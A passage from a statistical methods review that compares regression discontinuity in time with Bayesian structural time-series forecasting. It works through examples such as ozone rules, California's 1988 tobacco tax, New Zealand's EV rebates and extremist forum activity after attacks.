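Hausman and Rapson solve this by estimating the controls and the jump separately. In the first step, the analyst uses all eight years to estimate how ozone normally varies with the weather, the month and the day of the week, and keeps the part that these do not explain. For example, if a hot, dry Monday in July usually has a reading 0.30 above average and a particular one is 0.25 above, the remainder is −0.05. In the second step, the analyst fits the line and the jump to the remainders from the 30 days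 on either side. Error in the first step makes the final estimate less certain, so they recommend bootstrapping, which means repeating both steps on many resampled versions of the data to see how much the estimate varies.

The spread on the ozone data fell modestly, from 0.29 to 0.26. The first step also assumes that ozone responded to the weather the same way throughout the eight years, much as a static coefficient does in a BSTS model. The method still avoids the worst problem with a long window, that events years away can distort the estimated jump.

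### When the effect does not last

The polynomial overstated the effect that ended after a year, although that effect was never larger than −0.2. The regression contains a single step that lasts for all four years after the intervention, but ozone returned to its old level after one year. The polynomial therefore has to rise by the size of the step to cancel it out. Because it is smooth, it starts to rise before the intervention and is already part of the way up at the cut-off. If it is 0.07 too high there, the step has to be −0.27 to bring the fitted value down to the true −0.2.

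This is overfitting, since the curve bends to compensate for a wrong assumption about the effect. The criterion for choosing the polynomial contributed to this by selecting higher orders (the highest power of time in the curve), which averaged 4 with a constant effect and 6 with the one-year effect. Daily ozone is so noisy that a plot did not show the poor fit around the cut-off.

A straight line over a long window has the same problem, and there the bias has a simple formula. If the window is equally long on both sides and the effect lasts for a share $s$ of the time after the date, the expected estimate is

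$$\tau\,(4s - 3s^2)$$

An effect that lasts one of the four years has $s = 0.25$, so the regression recovers 81% of it, or −0.16. An effect that lasts one month gives −0.02. Hausman and Rapson got exactly these averages in their simulations on random noise, where the criterion nearly always chose a straight line. For an effect that lasts two thirds of the time, the estimate is −0.27, which is a third too large. The estimate can therefore lie outside the range between the early and late effects, so it is not an average of them.

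An unrelated event can cause the same problem. If a rule permanently lowers ozone by 0.2 but a new factory raises it by 0.2 a year later, the data look the same as if the rule's effect had ended after a year. Eleven of the fourteen studies assumed a constant effect in their main analysis, and RDiT alone cannot directly test that assumption.

### Pollution that lingers

An effect can also grow after the first day because pollution takes time to disperse. Suppose that half of each day's pollution is still in the air the next day, and that a rule cuts daily emissions by enough to lower pollution by 0.2. On the first day pollution is 0.2 lower. On the second day it is lower by another 0.2 and also by half of the first day's reduction, which makes 0.3. The third day's reduction is 0.35, and the total approaches 0.4. In general, if a share $\rho$ persists from one day to the next and the first-day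 effect is $\beta$, the long-run effect is

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\rho}$$

Statisticians call this kind of persistence autoregression. Hausman and Rapson estimated it for six pollutants at American monitors in 2004 and 2005, after allowing for weather and season. It ranged from 0.30 for sulphur dioxide to 0.51 for fine particles. They then simulated series with different amounts of persistence and a first-day effect of −0.2, and ran regressions that ignored the persistence:

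| Share that persists | Long-run effect | Polynomial, eight years | Line, 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22 | −0.23 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | −0.40 | −0.41 | −0.38 |
| 0.7 | −0.67 | −0.68 | −0.52 |
| 0.9 | −2.00 | −1.91 | −0.65 |

Most of the estimates are close to the long-run effect, even though an RD is supposed to measure the change at the cut-off. At a persistence of 0.5, the effect reaches 97% of its final size within five days, so nearly all of the 30 days show the long-run effect. At 0.9, the effect takes about three weeks to reach 90%. The fitted line gives most weight to the early days, when the effect is still growing, so its estimate matches neither the first-day effect nor the long-run one. For a rule on air quality, the long-run effect is usually more useful, because people's health depends on the pollution they breathe and not on one day's emissions.

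The analyst can separate the two effects by adding the previous day's pollution to the regression. With a persistence of 0.5, the eight-year polynomial then recovers both the −0.20 and the 0.50. The 30-day line gives −0.26 and 0.41 on average, with a very large spread.

This correction is wrong if only the noise persists. Ozone forms in hot weather, and hot spells last for days, so today's ozone can resemble yesterday's even if none of it stays in the air. A rule would then have its full effect on the first day. If the true effect is −0.2 and the noise has a persistence of 0.5, a regression that includes yesterday's ozone will give a first-day estimate of about −0.1. The long-run estimate, −0.1 / (1 − 0.5) = −0.2, is still right. To interpret the first-day estimate, the analyst therefore needs to know from the chemistry whether ozone itself stays in the air from one day to the next.

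### Acting before the date

In an ordinary RD, people may try to choose their side of the cut-off. An owner planning a 1,010-megawatt plant could build a 995-megawatt one instead to escape the rule. Owners who do this probably differ from those who don't, so plants just below the cut-off would no longer be a fair comparison for those just above it. The standard check, which the economist Justin McCrary proposed in 2008, is to compare the number of units just above and just below the cut-off. Forty plants between 980 and 1,000 megawatts and only ten between 1,000 and 1,020 would suggest that owners had avoided the rule.

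If the cut-off is a date and the observations are days, this test can never fail. The 30 days before a rule always contain 30 observations, even if plant owners installed their equipment early. Some guides still recommend the test, including Wuepper et al. (2025), *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data*, which lists it as a way to check RDiT's assumptions. Hausman and Rapson are right that it is uninformative in this setting.

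New Zealand's car market shows how large the problem can be. From July 2021 to December 2023 the government paid rebates on low-emission cars, and from April 2022 it charged fees on high-emission ones. Dunker and Garg (2026), in *Introducing and Repealing an EV Subsidy*, found that buyers rushed to register high-emission vehicles just before the fees began. New vehicles registered in March 2022 averaged 203 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, and those registered in April averaged 132. Based on the earlier trend, March's average would have been about 181, so roughly a third of the 71-gram drop came from the rush. The rush probably lowered April's figure too, because some people who would have bought a high-emission car that month had already bought one.

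The same happened in reverse when the rebates ended. Dunker and Garg fitted separate lines to the months before and after December 2023 and found a drop of about 2,360 battery cars a month. Part of that drop came from people rushing to buy before the deadline. The government also announced road charges for electric cars around the same time, and the data cannot separate the two policies' effects.

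Their estimate for the start of the rebates has a different weakness. The lines jump by about 690 battery cars a month in mid-2021, but electric-car registrations roughly tripled in the Australian state of Queensland too, which had no rebate until March 2022. Measured against Queensland, the average change in New Zealand was −0.10 on a logarithmic scale, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.24. An RDiT analysis of New Zealand's data alone would have counted growth that also happened elsewhere as an effect of the rebate.

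### Placebo dates, omitted days and other checks

Placebo tests work for RDiT as they do for BSTS, and a short window leaves room for many of them. If the lines are fitted to 30 days on each side of a date, eight years of data contain about 48 separate 60-day windows. *Let Time Tell* gives an example from monthly American data on background checks for handgun buyers. A regression with a straight trend and a seasonal pattern produced false effects in 58 to 67% of the placebo months, because the trend was not straight and the intervals did not allow for that. Placebo dates cannot reveal another event on the real date, so Hausman and Rapson suggest running the regression on nearby places without the rule, and on variables such as the weather that the rule could not have changed.

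Omitting the days next to the cut-off, known as a "donut" RD, helps if people changed their behaviour only briefly. If the analyst removes a week on each side, a car buyer who brought a purchase forward by three days no longer affects the estimate. The estimate becomes less precise, because the omitted days were the most informative and the fitted lines must be extrapolated across the gap. With the 30-day limit unchanged, removing seven days on each side raises the standard deviation of the jump by about 70%, from 0.52 to 0.87 in the earlier example with independent noise. A donut RD would not have solved the problem in New Zealand at the end of 2023, when the rush lasted for months.

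Four of the fourteen studies ran placebo tests, and two omitted days near the cut-off. Most varied either the bandwidth or the polynomial order, but only six varied both.

In *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, Cassee and Feldt (2025) reran a study that Cassee had co-written on 685 software projects that began to test their code automatically. The original RDiT analysis had found that people afterwards wrote fewer comments when reviewing each other's code but changed the code as much as before. Cassee and Feldt varied nine choices, including the number and length of the time periods, the days omitted and the way of averaging, which gave 3,072 analyses. Only six matched the original on every result. Changing the length of the periods alone altered the overall outcome in 86.3% of cases.

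The low count of six full matches makes the original study look worse than it was. An analysis counted as a match only if it reproduced the direction and significance of twelve coefficients across four outcomes, and in about a third of the analyses at least one of the four models could not be fitted. For each of the two outcomes about comments, about a fifth of the analyses matched, and few pointed in the opposite direction. But all six full matches used 45-day periods, while the original study used 30-day ones. Results were especially unstable for windows shorter than a year, so a narrow window, which protects against unrelated events, can also make the conclusion depend on minor choices.

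### Averaging over models with and without a jump

A standard RD regression always estimates a jump, even if there is none. In *Bayesian model averaging for nonparametric discontinuity design*, Hinne, Leeftink and colleagues (2022) instead compare a model that fits one continuous curve to all the data with a model that fits separate, unrelated curves before and after the cut-off. The Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the probabilities of the observed data under the two models, measures how strongly the data support one model over the other.

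The final estimate averages over both models. If the models were equally probable beforehand and the data are three times as probable with a jump as without, the jump model now has a probability of 75%. If that model estimates a jump of −0.20, the average is −0.15, because the other model contributes zero. The spike-and-slab prior treats a doubtful control series the same way.

The curves are Gaussian processes, which assume that nearby points have similar values but do not impose a particular shape such as a straight line. A length-scale parameter sets how quickly this similarity fades with distance. It replaces the bandwidth, so observations lose influence gradually with distance instead of being cut off at a fixed point. Branson, Rischard and colleagues (2017), in *A Nonparametric Bayesian Methodology for Regression Discontinuity Designs*, had already used Gaussian processes to estimate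 the size of a jump, but they did not compare their model with one that had no jump.

In simulations, averaging reduced the error when the true jump was small or absent. It pulled the estimates of some medium-sized jumps too far towards zero and made no difference to large ones. Hinne and colleagues also reanalysed a claim that US candidates for governor who narrowly win live longer than those who narrowly lose. A standard RD estimated that winners lived 9.4 years longer (p = 0.019). In the Bayesian comparison, the data were about equally probable with and without a jump, so the result was inconclusive.

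The answer still depends on which curves the analyst allows. Hinne and colleagues tested whether support for populist parties in the Netherlands changes abruptly at an old religious border. They found overwhelming evidence of a jump when they used straight-line trends. Flexible curves fitted the votes much better, and with them the data were about 33 times as probable without a jump as with one.

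The method does not yet include control variables, so an analyst working with time series would first have to remove the effects of weekdays and weather, perhaps with Hausman and Rapson's first step. An analyst using a model with a repeating pattern can also find a jump at the cut-off when the series changed at some other time. Hinne and colleagues suggest sliding the cut-off along the series to check that the evidence is strongest at the true cut-off.

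## The two methods compared on California's 1988 tobacco tax

In November 1988, 58% of California's voters approved Proposition 99, which raised the state tax on cigarettes by 25 cents a pack from 1 January 1989. This was a large increase, since a pack had cost about 89 cents on average from 1980 to 1988. The law set aside the revenue for anti-smoking education, health services and tobacco research, so its effect on smoking includes any effect of that spending.

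The law became a standard example for comparing methods after Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller used it to demonstrate synthetic control in 2010. Their data give yearly cigarette sales per head in 39 states from 1970 to 2000. California's sales averaged 116.0 packs a head up to 1988 and 60.4 packs afterwards, but smoking was falling across the country. Mendez, in *Six Ways to Evaluate a Policy using R*, applied six methods to these data, one of them in two versions:

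| Method | What the figure measures | Estimate (packs a head) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Change in average, 1984–88 to 1989–93 | −27.0 | −37.4 to −16.6 |
| Difference-in-differences with Nevada | The same, minus Nevada's change | −5.7 | −16.3 to 4.9 |
| Straight-line forecast | Average gap, 1989–2000 | −28.3 | |
| ARIMA forecast | Average gap, 1989–2000 | +4.5 | −29.1 to 38.2 |
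| RDiT | Jump in 1989 | −20.1 | −31.0 to −9.1 |
| Synthetic control | Average gap, 1989–2000 | −18.9 | |
| BSTS | Average gap, 1989–2000 | −12.8 | −31.9 to 5.7 |

Mendez concludes that five of the six methods agree on a fall of 13 to 20 packs, but in the table only the estimates from RDiT, synthetic control and BSTS lie in that range. The RDiT and BSTS estimates do so only after rounding.

The two forecasts that use only California's own past sales differ by 33 packs. One is a straight line that continues the average decline from 1970 to 1988. The other comes from an ARIMA model, chosen automatically by software, which assumes the decline will keep speeding up as it did in the 1980s. The ARIMA forecast is lower than California's actual sales, so the tax appears to have raised smoking. Nineteen yearly figures are too few to show which forecast is right.

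The comparison with Nevada also assumes that, without the tax, California's sales would have fallen by as many packs as Nevada's. Nevada's average fell from 143.1 to 121.8 packs and California's from 99.0 to 72.0, which gives an estimated effect of −5.7 packs. But Nevadans bought far more cigarettes, so their fall was only 15%, compared with 27% in California. If California's sales would also have fallen by 15% without the tax, they would have averaged 84.2 packs, and the estimated effect would be −12.3.

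Synthetic control predicts California's sales from a weighted average of Utah, Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut. In 1988 this average was 91.4 packs, and California's sales were 90.1. To test the result, Mendez repeated the analysis 38 times, pretending each time that a different state had passed the tax. For each state he divided the squared prediction error after 1988 by the squared error before 1988. California's ratio was 124, and the next highest, Georgia's, was 47. If California were no different from the other states, it would rank first by chance one time in 39, or 2.6%.

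### Why RDiT found a 20-pack jump

The RDiT regression fits one straight line to 1970–88 and another to 1989–2000. The earlier line falls by 1.8 packs a year and would reach 98.4 packs in 1989. The later line starts at 78.4, and the difference is the estimated jump of 20.1 packs. Mendez interprets this as an immediate drop of about 20 packs.

Actual sales fell by only 7.7 packs a head, from 90.1 in 1988 to 82.4 in 1989. Most of the estimated jump comes from the line fitted to the pre-tax years, which passes through 100.2 in 1988, ten packs above the true figure. Half of the gap therefore existed a year before the tax. Sales were about 123 packs in 1970, 127 in 1975, 120 in 1980 and 90 in 1988, and a single line through those years ends too high because it averages the flat 1970s with the steep 1980s. If sales had kept falling at the 1980–88 rate of 3.8 packs a year, they would have reached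 86.3 in 1989, and the tax would account for only about 4 packs in its first year.

Yearly data make it hard to rely only on observations close to the tax. An ordinary RDiT compares the days just before a date with the days just after it, but the nearest observations here are yearly totals for 1988 and 1989. Two years on each side would give four observations for a regression with four coefficients, which would fit them perfectly whatever had happened. Mendez therefore used all 31 years. His estimate then depends on a trend fitted over 19 years, the kind of long extrapolation that RDiT is supposed to avoid. His interval allows for errors that persist from year to year, but it assumes that the two straight lines are correct.

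Monthly sales would allow a closer comparison but could introduce a different problem. Smokers knew in November that the price would rise in January. If they stocked up in December, as New Zealand's car buyers did before the new fees, RDiT would overstate the tax's effect.

Long periods also make the jump ambiguous. Huntington-Klein, in *Textbooks (Including Mine) Are a Little Wrong about Interrupted Time Series*, points out that the usual coefficient measures the gap between the two fitted curves at a single instant, while most readers take it as the change from the last period before the event to the first period after it. He simulated monthly unemployment with a true rise of 10 percentage points in April 2020, followed by a rapid decline. The coefficient was 10.7 because the regression extended the steep post-event curve back into March. Subtracting the fitted value for March from the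 one for April gave 10.0.

For California, the gap between the lines is 18.6 packs measured in 1988 and 20.1 measured in 1989. Huntington-Klein's correction gives 21.8, the fall from the fitted value for 1988 to the fitted value for 1989. His correction works well when the series was flat before the event, but California's was already falling, so the 21.8 includes 1.8 packs that the earlier line would have fallen anyway. Comparing both lines in the first taxed year, as Mendez does, is better here. These differences are small beside the ten packs that come from the wrong trend.

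### What went into the BSTS estimate

Mendez ran CausalImpact with a local level and static coefficients, fitted to the 19 years up to 1988. The model forecast average sales of 73.2 packs per person a year for 1989 to 2000, with an interval from 54.7 to 92.3. Actual sales averaged 60.4, so the estimated effect was −12.8 packs a year, or about 154 packs per person over the twelve years. CausalImpact's trend has no slope, so the forecast decline after 1988 had to come from the controls.

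The interval for the effect, −31.9 to 5.7, contains every other estimate in the table, so the seven-pack difference between BSTS and RDiT is not evidence that the two methods disagree. The interval also includes zero, so it is consistent with no effect. Mendez reports a 92% probability that the effect is not zero, but this is the package's one-sided figure, which averages about 75% when an intervention has no effect.

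The controls were a poor choice. The data had 195 columns: cigarette sales, income, beer consumption, the share of young people and the price of cigarettes in each of 39 states. One column was California's sales, which left 194 candidate controls for 19 observations. Even if they were all random noise, the best one would typically explain about 40% of the variation in California's sales. By the inclusion formula from the advertising study, with three controls expected, that series would have about a 20% chance of entering the model. Real sales, prices and incomes also have trends, so an irrelevant series can fit well even more easily.

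One of the 194 controls was the price of cigarettes in California, which the tax raised. Sales fell as prices rose before 1989, so a model that used this series would probably give it a negative coefficient. The tax would then lower the forecast, and the estimated effect would be too small. For example, if the coefficient were −0.3 packs for each cent, a 25-cent tax would lower the forecast by 7.5 packs. The package's summary does not print the coefficients, so the size of this error is unknown.

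When Mendez used only other states' cigarette sales as controls, the estimate was about −21 packs, with an interval from −40 to 2.4. *Structural Bayesian Time Series*, a chapter of an online book that presents the same analysis, suggests that the extra controls may have either made the estimate more robust or diluted the true effect. Dilution is more likely because the extra controls included California's cigarette price.

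Many of the extra controls also had missing values, including 55% of the figures for beer and 32% of those for young people. Mendez filled the gaps with a machine-learning method. The chapter warns that if such a method is given California's sales after 1989, it may carry the effect of the tax into the controls, which would again make the estimate too small. The published code passes the whole data set to the method, including those sales. It also fills each gap only once and treats the guesses as real data. The chapter estimates that allowing for uncertainty in the guesses would widen the interval by one to three packs.

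The estimates based on other states' sales are the most credible here. Synthetic control gives −18.9, and BSTS without the extra controls gives about −21. RDiT measures something else, so its similar estimate of −20.1 does not confirm them.

### The jump and the average gap

RDiT uses observations from both sides of the intervention date to estimate the jump at that date. BSTS fits its model only to the pre-period and estimates the average gap over a post-period that the analyst chooses.

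The two lines in the RDiT regression give both quantities for California. In 1989 the lines are 20.1 packs apart. The later line falls by 1.5 packs a year more than the earlier one, so by 2000 the gap is 36.5 packs. The average gap over the twelve years is 28.3 packs, which is the table's estimate for the straight-line forecast. The two entries in the table use the same data and differ only because one measures the gap in 1989 and the other measures the average gap over the twelve years.

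BSTS also reports an average over the twelve years, so its −12.8 is comparable to the straight line's average of −28.3. The gap between the two methods is therefore much larger than it appears in the table. Most of it arises because the straight line starts ten packs too high in 1988 and doesn't account for what happened in other states.

The choice of quantity matters most when an effect builds up slowly. Suppose an intervention raises daily sales by 1 unit on the first day, 2 on the second, and so on until the effect levels off at 10. With a perfect forecast, BSTS would estimate the daily effects correctly, and their average would be 8.5 over thirty days or 9.5 over ninety. An RDiT with 30 days on each side would fit a straight line to the thirty effects and estimate a jump of about 5, although the effect is 1 on the first day and 10 in the long run.

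If the effect instead grew by 0.1 units every day throughout the month, RDiT would estimate a jump close to zero and a change in slope of 0.1, while BSTS would estimate an average effect of about 1.6 units. Someone who looked only at the jump would conclude that the intervention had failed.

A jump is more convincing evidence of cause than a gradual change, because few other causes act overnight, whereas many could produce a slow rise over a month. A shop owner who wants to know how many extra units a campaign sold needs the average gap or the total. If the owner doubts that the campaign had any effect, the jump is more useful, provided that customers could respond at once.

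### Irregular effects in simulations

Menchetti and colleagues tested how much the assumed shape of an effect matters. Their method, C-ARIMA, fits an ARIMA model to the pre-period and subtracts its forecast from the observed values, as in their supermarket study. They compared it with a regression that uses the whole series and assumes the intervention shifts the level by a constant amount. This regression resembles the long-window regressions that many RDiT studies use, but it is not RDiT because it has no bandwidth and no separate slopes.

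They generated 1,000 daily series covering 2017 to 2019, each with a weekly pattern and two control variables, and placed an intervention at the end of June 2019. In some runs it raised the series by a fixed percentage. In others it had an irregular effect, which began at 10%, climbed to 40%, declined and rose again. The table gives the typical error as a share of the true average effect:

| True effect | Method | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months |
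|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 10% | Forecast | 42% | 38% | 34% |
| Constant 10% | Step regression | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Constant 100% | Forecast | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| Constant 100% | Step regression | 6% | 7% | 7% |
| Irregular | Forecast | 24% | 14% | 17% |
| Irregular | Step regression | 42% | 61% | 46% |

For a small constant effect, the step regression was about three times as accurate as the forecast because it correctly assumed the effect's shape. Its intervals were also much narrower, about 11 units wide compared with 26 to 42 for the forecast. When the effect was irregular, the forecast was more accurate, and its intervals contained the true effect about 94% of the time, while the regression's almost never did.

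The coverage figures make the forecast look somewhat better than it is. Menchetti and colleagues measured its coverage for single days, which can be good even when the interval for the average is too narrow. The regression's coverage also fell to about 25% when the effect was a constant 100%, probably because a doubling adds more units on busy days than on quiet ones, so the effect was not constant in units. The simulated series had no wandering level, which favors a forecast and is why the forecast's errors shrank over six months instead of growing.

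An RDiT with a narrow window would avoid some of the regression's errors. In the irregular case, it could give an estimate close to the initial 10%, but it would give no information about the later peak of 40%.

On real data the two approaches can differ just as much. For one brand of biscuits in the Florence supermarket, the forecast method estimated that the price cut raised sales by 63% in the first month, while the step regression found no change. After six months the estimates were 38% and 32%. Nobody knows the true effect, but estimates for the first few weeks can depend heavily on the method.

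### Can a forecast define an effect?

Schaffe-Odeleye, Takanashi and colleagues (2026) object in *Dynamic causal inference with time series data* that CausalImpact and similar methods define causal effects only implicitly, through a model's forecasts. If the effect of an intervention is by definition the observed value minus the model's forecast, no model's estimate can be wrong. Mendez's estimates of −12.8 packs with all the controls and −21 with fewer would both be correct.

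In their introduction, Brodersen and colleagues define the effect as the difference between the observed series and the series that would have been observed without the intervention. This definition does not involve a model. How many cigarettes California would have sold without the tax is a fact, even if nobody can observe it, so −12.8 and −21 are estimates of the same unknown number, and at least one of them is wrong.

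Menchetti and colleagues define the effect more formally. For each day, they consider two potential outcomes, the value with the intervention and the value without it, and define the effect as the difference. They list the assumptions needed to estimate it before choosing ARIMA, so a BSTS model could replace ARIMA without changing the definition.

Carlson and Shephard give conditions under which the difference between two predictions, one with the intervention and one without, equals the intervention's average effect. The main condition is that, among cases with the same history and observed features, whether the intervention happened is unrelated to what the outcomes would have been with or without it.

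Californians approved the tax while smoking was already falling fast, perhaps because public opinion had turned against it. The condition may hold if past sales reflect that change in opinion. But if opinion was about to reduce smoking further in a way past sales did not yet show, the condition fails and the forecast is too high. The same objection applies to any method that uses only past data, however it defines the effect.

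The two methods still estimate different quantities. Schaffe-Odeleye and colleagues compare expected paths, meaning the average over all the ways the series could have gone. BSTS compares the one path that occurred with a forecast. Suppose a shop would sell an average of 110 units a day with a campaign and 100 without it, but happens to sell 113 on the first day. The effect on the expected path is 10. With a perfect model, BSTS would estimate 13 for that day, with an interval wide enough to allow for luck. Over many days the luck averages out, and the average BSTS estimate approaches 10. A firm deciding whether to repeat the campaign needs the expected effect.

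Schaffe-Odeleye and colleagues estimate the intervention's effect from a single series by fitting a state-space model to all the data, before and after the intervention. Like Harvey and Durbin's seat-belt model, it has a term for a lasting change in level, but it also has terms for a one-off shock and a change in slope. They compute the counterfactual by setting all three terms to zero in the fitted model.

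They tested this on simulated monthly series in which an intervention raised the outcome at first and lowered it in the long run. With one treated series and no controls, C-ARIMA's mean squared error was about four times their model's over 72 months and about three times over 240 months. At 240 months, C-ARIMA's 95% intervals contained the true effect 88% of the time, compared with 94% for theirs.

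Part of this advantage comes from the test's design. The simulated intervention consisted of a one-off shock and a lasting change, and the fitted model had a term for each. The test also scored every method on the expected path, so random noise in the observed values counted as error for C-ARIMA, which is meant to estimate what happened on the path that occurred. The test did not include CausalImpact. Their approach is promising when an analyst can guess the general shape of an effect, but they have not shown that it works better when the guess is wrong.

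Defining the effect first, as they do, also does not remove the need for a model. They say that with one treated series "some form of structural restriction is unavoidable". An analyst of a single series has to choose an assumption about how it would have continued without the intervention.

### Precision over thirty days

When an effect is immediate and constant, the jump and the average gap are equal, so the two methods can be compared on precision alone. Suppose daily noise has a standard deviation of 1, the analyst knows the size of the noise and the drift, and there are no controls. The intervention happened 30 days ago, and RDiT fits a line to the 30 days on each side of it. The forecast comes from a local level model with a long history, which is four years (1,460 days) in the case without drift.

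For $h$ days after the date, the variance of the forecast's estimate of the average effect is

$$P_n + q\,\frac{(h+1)(2h+1)}{6h} + \frac{1}{h} .$$

This is the exact form of the approximation in the section on simulations, where $P_n$ is the uncertainty about the level on the last day before the intervention. The middle term comes from the level's movement afterwards, and $q$ is the square of the drift. A random step on the first day shifts the level on all thirty days, while a step on the last day shifts it on only one, so the share of days affected falls from $30/30$ to $1/30$. The squares of these shares add up to $(30^2 + 29^2 + \dots + 1^2)/30^2$, or about 10.5, which is the coefficient of $q$.

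| Drift | Uncertain level | Movement after the date | Noise | Standard error, forecast | Standard error, RDiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.105 | 0.033 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.181 | 0.420 | 0.033 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Without drift, the forecast is nearly three times as precise as RDiT. Four years of data determine the level almost exactly, so nearly all the error is noise in the thirty days after the date. RDiT would need about 235 days on each side to match it. With a drift of 0.1, old observations are little help in estimating the current level, and most of the forecast's advantage disappears. The two methods are equally precise at a drift of about 0.17, and beyond that RDiT is slightly better.

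Without drift, the smallest effect that an analyst would detect four times out of five (2.8 standard errors) is 0.5 times the noise for the forecast and 1.4 times the noise for RDiT. With a drift of 0.2, it is more than twice the noise for both. A shop that sells 100 units a day with noise of 5 could therefore detect a 3% increase with a forecast if its sales didn't drift. If they drifted that much, the increase would have to be about 11% for either method to detect it.

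The comparison is a little unfair to RDiT, which estimates a slope on each side while the forecast assumes there is none. Without slopes, RDiT would reduce to the difference between the two 30-day averages, which has a standard error of 0.26 in the case without drift. The slopes are worth the larger standard error if the series has a trend. Suppose sales rise steadily by 0.02 a day and the analyst forecasts with a local level and a drift of 0.1. On the last day before the intervention, the filter's estimate is 0.19 below the true level, and the forecast then stays flat while sales keep rising. Over the thirty days the forecast is too low by 0.5 on average, as much as its standard error. RDiT avoids this bias because its lines follow the trend.

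RDiT also depends less on getting the drift right. Suppose the true drift is 0.1 but the analyst assumes there is none. With RDiT, the analyst would report a standard error of 0.52 when the true one is 0.59, and a 95% interval would contain the true effect about 91% of the time. With the forecast, the analyst would use the average of the past four years as the level and report a standard error of 0.18. The true one would be about 2.2, because the level could have drifted far from that average. Four years of daily data would normally reveal this mistake, but a short pre-period might not.

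These standard errors don't account for other events on the same date. If a competitor closes on the day a campaign starts, adding 2 sales a day, both estimates are too high by 2 and neither interval gets wider. The US Surgeon General's 1988 report on nicotine addiction may have been such an event in California. If it reduced smoking everywhere, sales in other states fell too, and synthetic control and BSTS could account for that. The RDiT regression used only California's sales, so its estimate of the tax's effect would include the fall. An event that affected only California around the same time would have biased all three estimates.

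## Effects within days, after attacks and after a system change

A forecast is usually more precise than RDiT over a single week, although the two can be about equally precise over thirty days if the level drifts enough. With daily noise of standard deviation 1 and a drift of 0.1, the forecast's estimate of the average effect over seven days has a standard error of 0.52. An RDiT that fits a line to seven days on each side has a standard error of about 1.1, because seven days are too few to estimate a slope well. Dropping the slopes and comparing one week's average with the next gives a standard error of 0.58, nearly as small as the forecast's.

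Short horizons also make estimates more fragile. In a week of daily data, one unusual day is a seventh of the observations, and a weekend can be mistaken for an effect of the intervention. Two studies from 2026 show how much these problems matter.

### Three forums and 36 events

*Triggered* (de Kock and Hovy, 2026) examines whether violent events make people post more on extremist forums. It covers Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynistic one, from 2018 to 2024. The comparison is Reddit's news forum, r/News, where the data end in December 2022. For each day, the study counts the people who posted and the number of posts per person. On an average day, 147 people posted on Stormfront, 336 on Incels and about 10,000 on r/News.

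The 36 events took place between March 2019 and July 2024. Most were attacks that others had linked to far-right or misogynistic ideas, but the list also includes the 2020 American election and the killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani.

For each event, de Kock and Hovy fitted a structural model to the eleven weeks before it and forecast the following seven days. The model had a level and slope that could change over time, a seasonal component, and predictors. The predictors were the forum's activity 23 weeks and a year earlier, the day of the week, and the total volume of news in GDELT, a database of online news from around the world.

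De Kock and Hovy followed the design of Brodersen and colleagues but fitted the model by maximum likelihood instead of Bayesian methods. They estimated about nine regression coefficients, along with the sizes of the noise and of the random steps, from 77 daily observations. They then forecast as if these estimates were exact, which makes the intervals too narrow. As a safeguard, they counted an effect only if the 99% interval for the week's total excluded zero, and they corrected for testing 36 events.

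| Forum | Events tested | Events with an effect | Largest rise in daily posters | Largest rise in posts per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront | 36 | 9 | 41% (Oakland shooting) | 40% (Capitol riot) |
| r/News | 26 | 9 | 129% (Oakland shooting) | 26% (Kyle Rittenhouse shooting) |
| Incels | 36 | 1 | none | 26% (Nashville school shooting) |

De Kock and Hovy note that r/News and Stormfront each responded to nine events, but r/News had ten fewer events to respond to. Of the 26 events up to the end of 2022, Stormfront responded to seven.

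The reported 129% makes sense only as a percentage of the forecast. The paper's printed formula divides the effect by the observed activity, and that share can never exceed 100%. If 10,000 people would have posted each day and 22,900 did, the extra 12,900 are 129% of the forecast but only 56% of the observed number.

Several attacks by self-described incels had no detectable effect on the number of posts on the Incels forum. De Kock and Hovy suggest that it can take more than a week for people to learn an attacker's motive, or that users may have changed what they posted about but not how much they posted. Averaging over seven days also makes short reactions look smaller. If posting doubled for two days and then returned to normal, the average increase over the week would be 29%.

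### Events in the same week

The largest estimated effect on both Stormfront and r/News is for a shooting in Oakland on 29 May 2020, which involved the far-right Boogaloo movement. George Floyd had died four days earlier, and protests were spreading across the United States. The seven-day windows for the two events share three days, and the rise on r/News is almost the same for both, 125% for Floyd's murder and 129% for the shooting. De Kock and Hovy acknowledge that the method cannot separate events so close together, and the shooting probably contributed little to the 129% rise.

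The overlap also affects the forecast, because the eleven weeks before the Oakland shooting include the first days after Floyd's murder and the model treats part of that surge as normal activity. An analyst could instead end the pre-period before the murder and estimate one effect for both events, but no choice of dates would show how much the shooting added.

Another event on the list has the wrong date. De Kock and Hovy place a shootout in Santa Cruz County, also linked to the Boogaloo movement, on 6 May 2020, but it took place on 6 June. They find that posts per person on r/News rose by 18% in the week after 6 May. That rise had some other cause or was a false positive, and the method could not reveal the mistake because the only information it uses about an event is its date.

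Earlier events can also affect the forecast through the predictors. For the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, one predictor is activity a year earlier, which falls partly in the week after Soleimani's death, when 46% more people than forecast posted on r/News. If the model gave that predictor a positive coefficient, it forecast too much activity after the riot and understated the riot's effect.

### News volume as a control

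De Kock and Hovy took their design from *The Effect of Extremist Violence on Hateful Speech Online* (Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues, 2018), which studied 13 attacks. It covered January 2016 to July 2017 and followed 825 search terms on Twitter and 1,257 on Reddit, most of them expressions of hatred or replies to it. It fitted its model by maximum likelihood and also forecast one week, because earlier research had found that messages about an attack in Britain stopped spreading within two days.

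Controlling for the volume of news is sensible because people post more when there is more to discuss, but an attack also generates news. Much of an attack's influence on a forum presumably comes through that news, so the control removes part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. Suppose that posting rises by 0.5% for every 1% of extra news, and an attack raises posting by 20% and news volume by 10%. The extra news raises the forecast by about 5%, so the estimated effect is about 14% rather than 20%.

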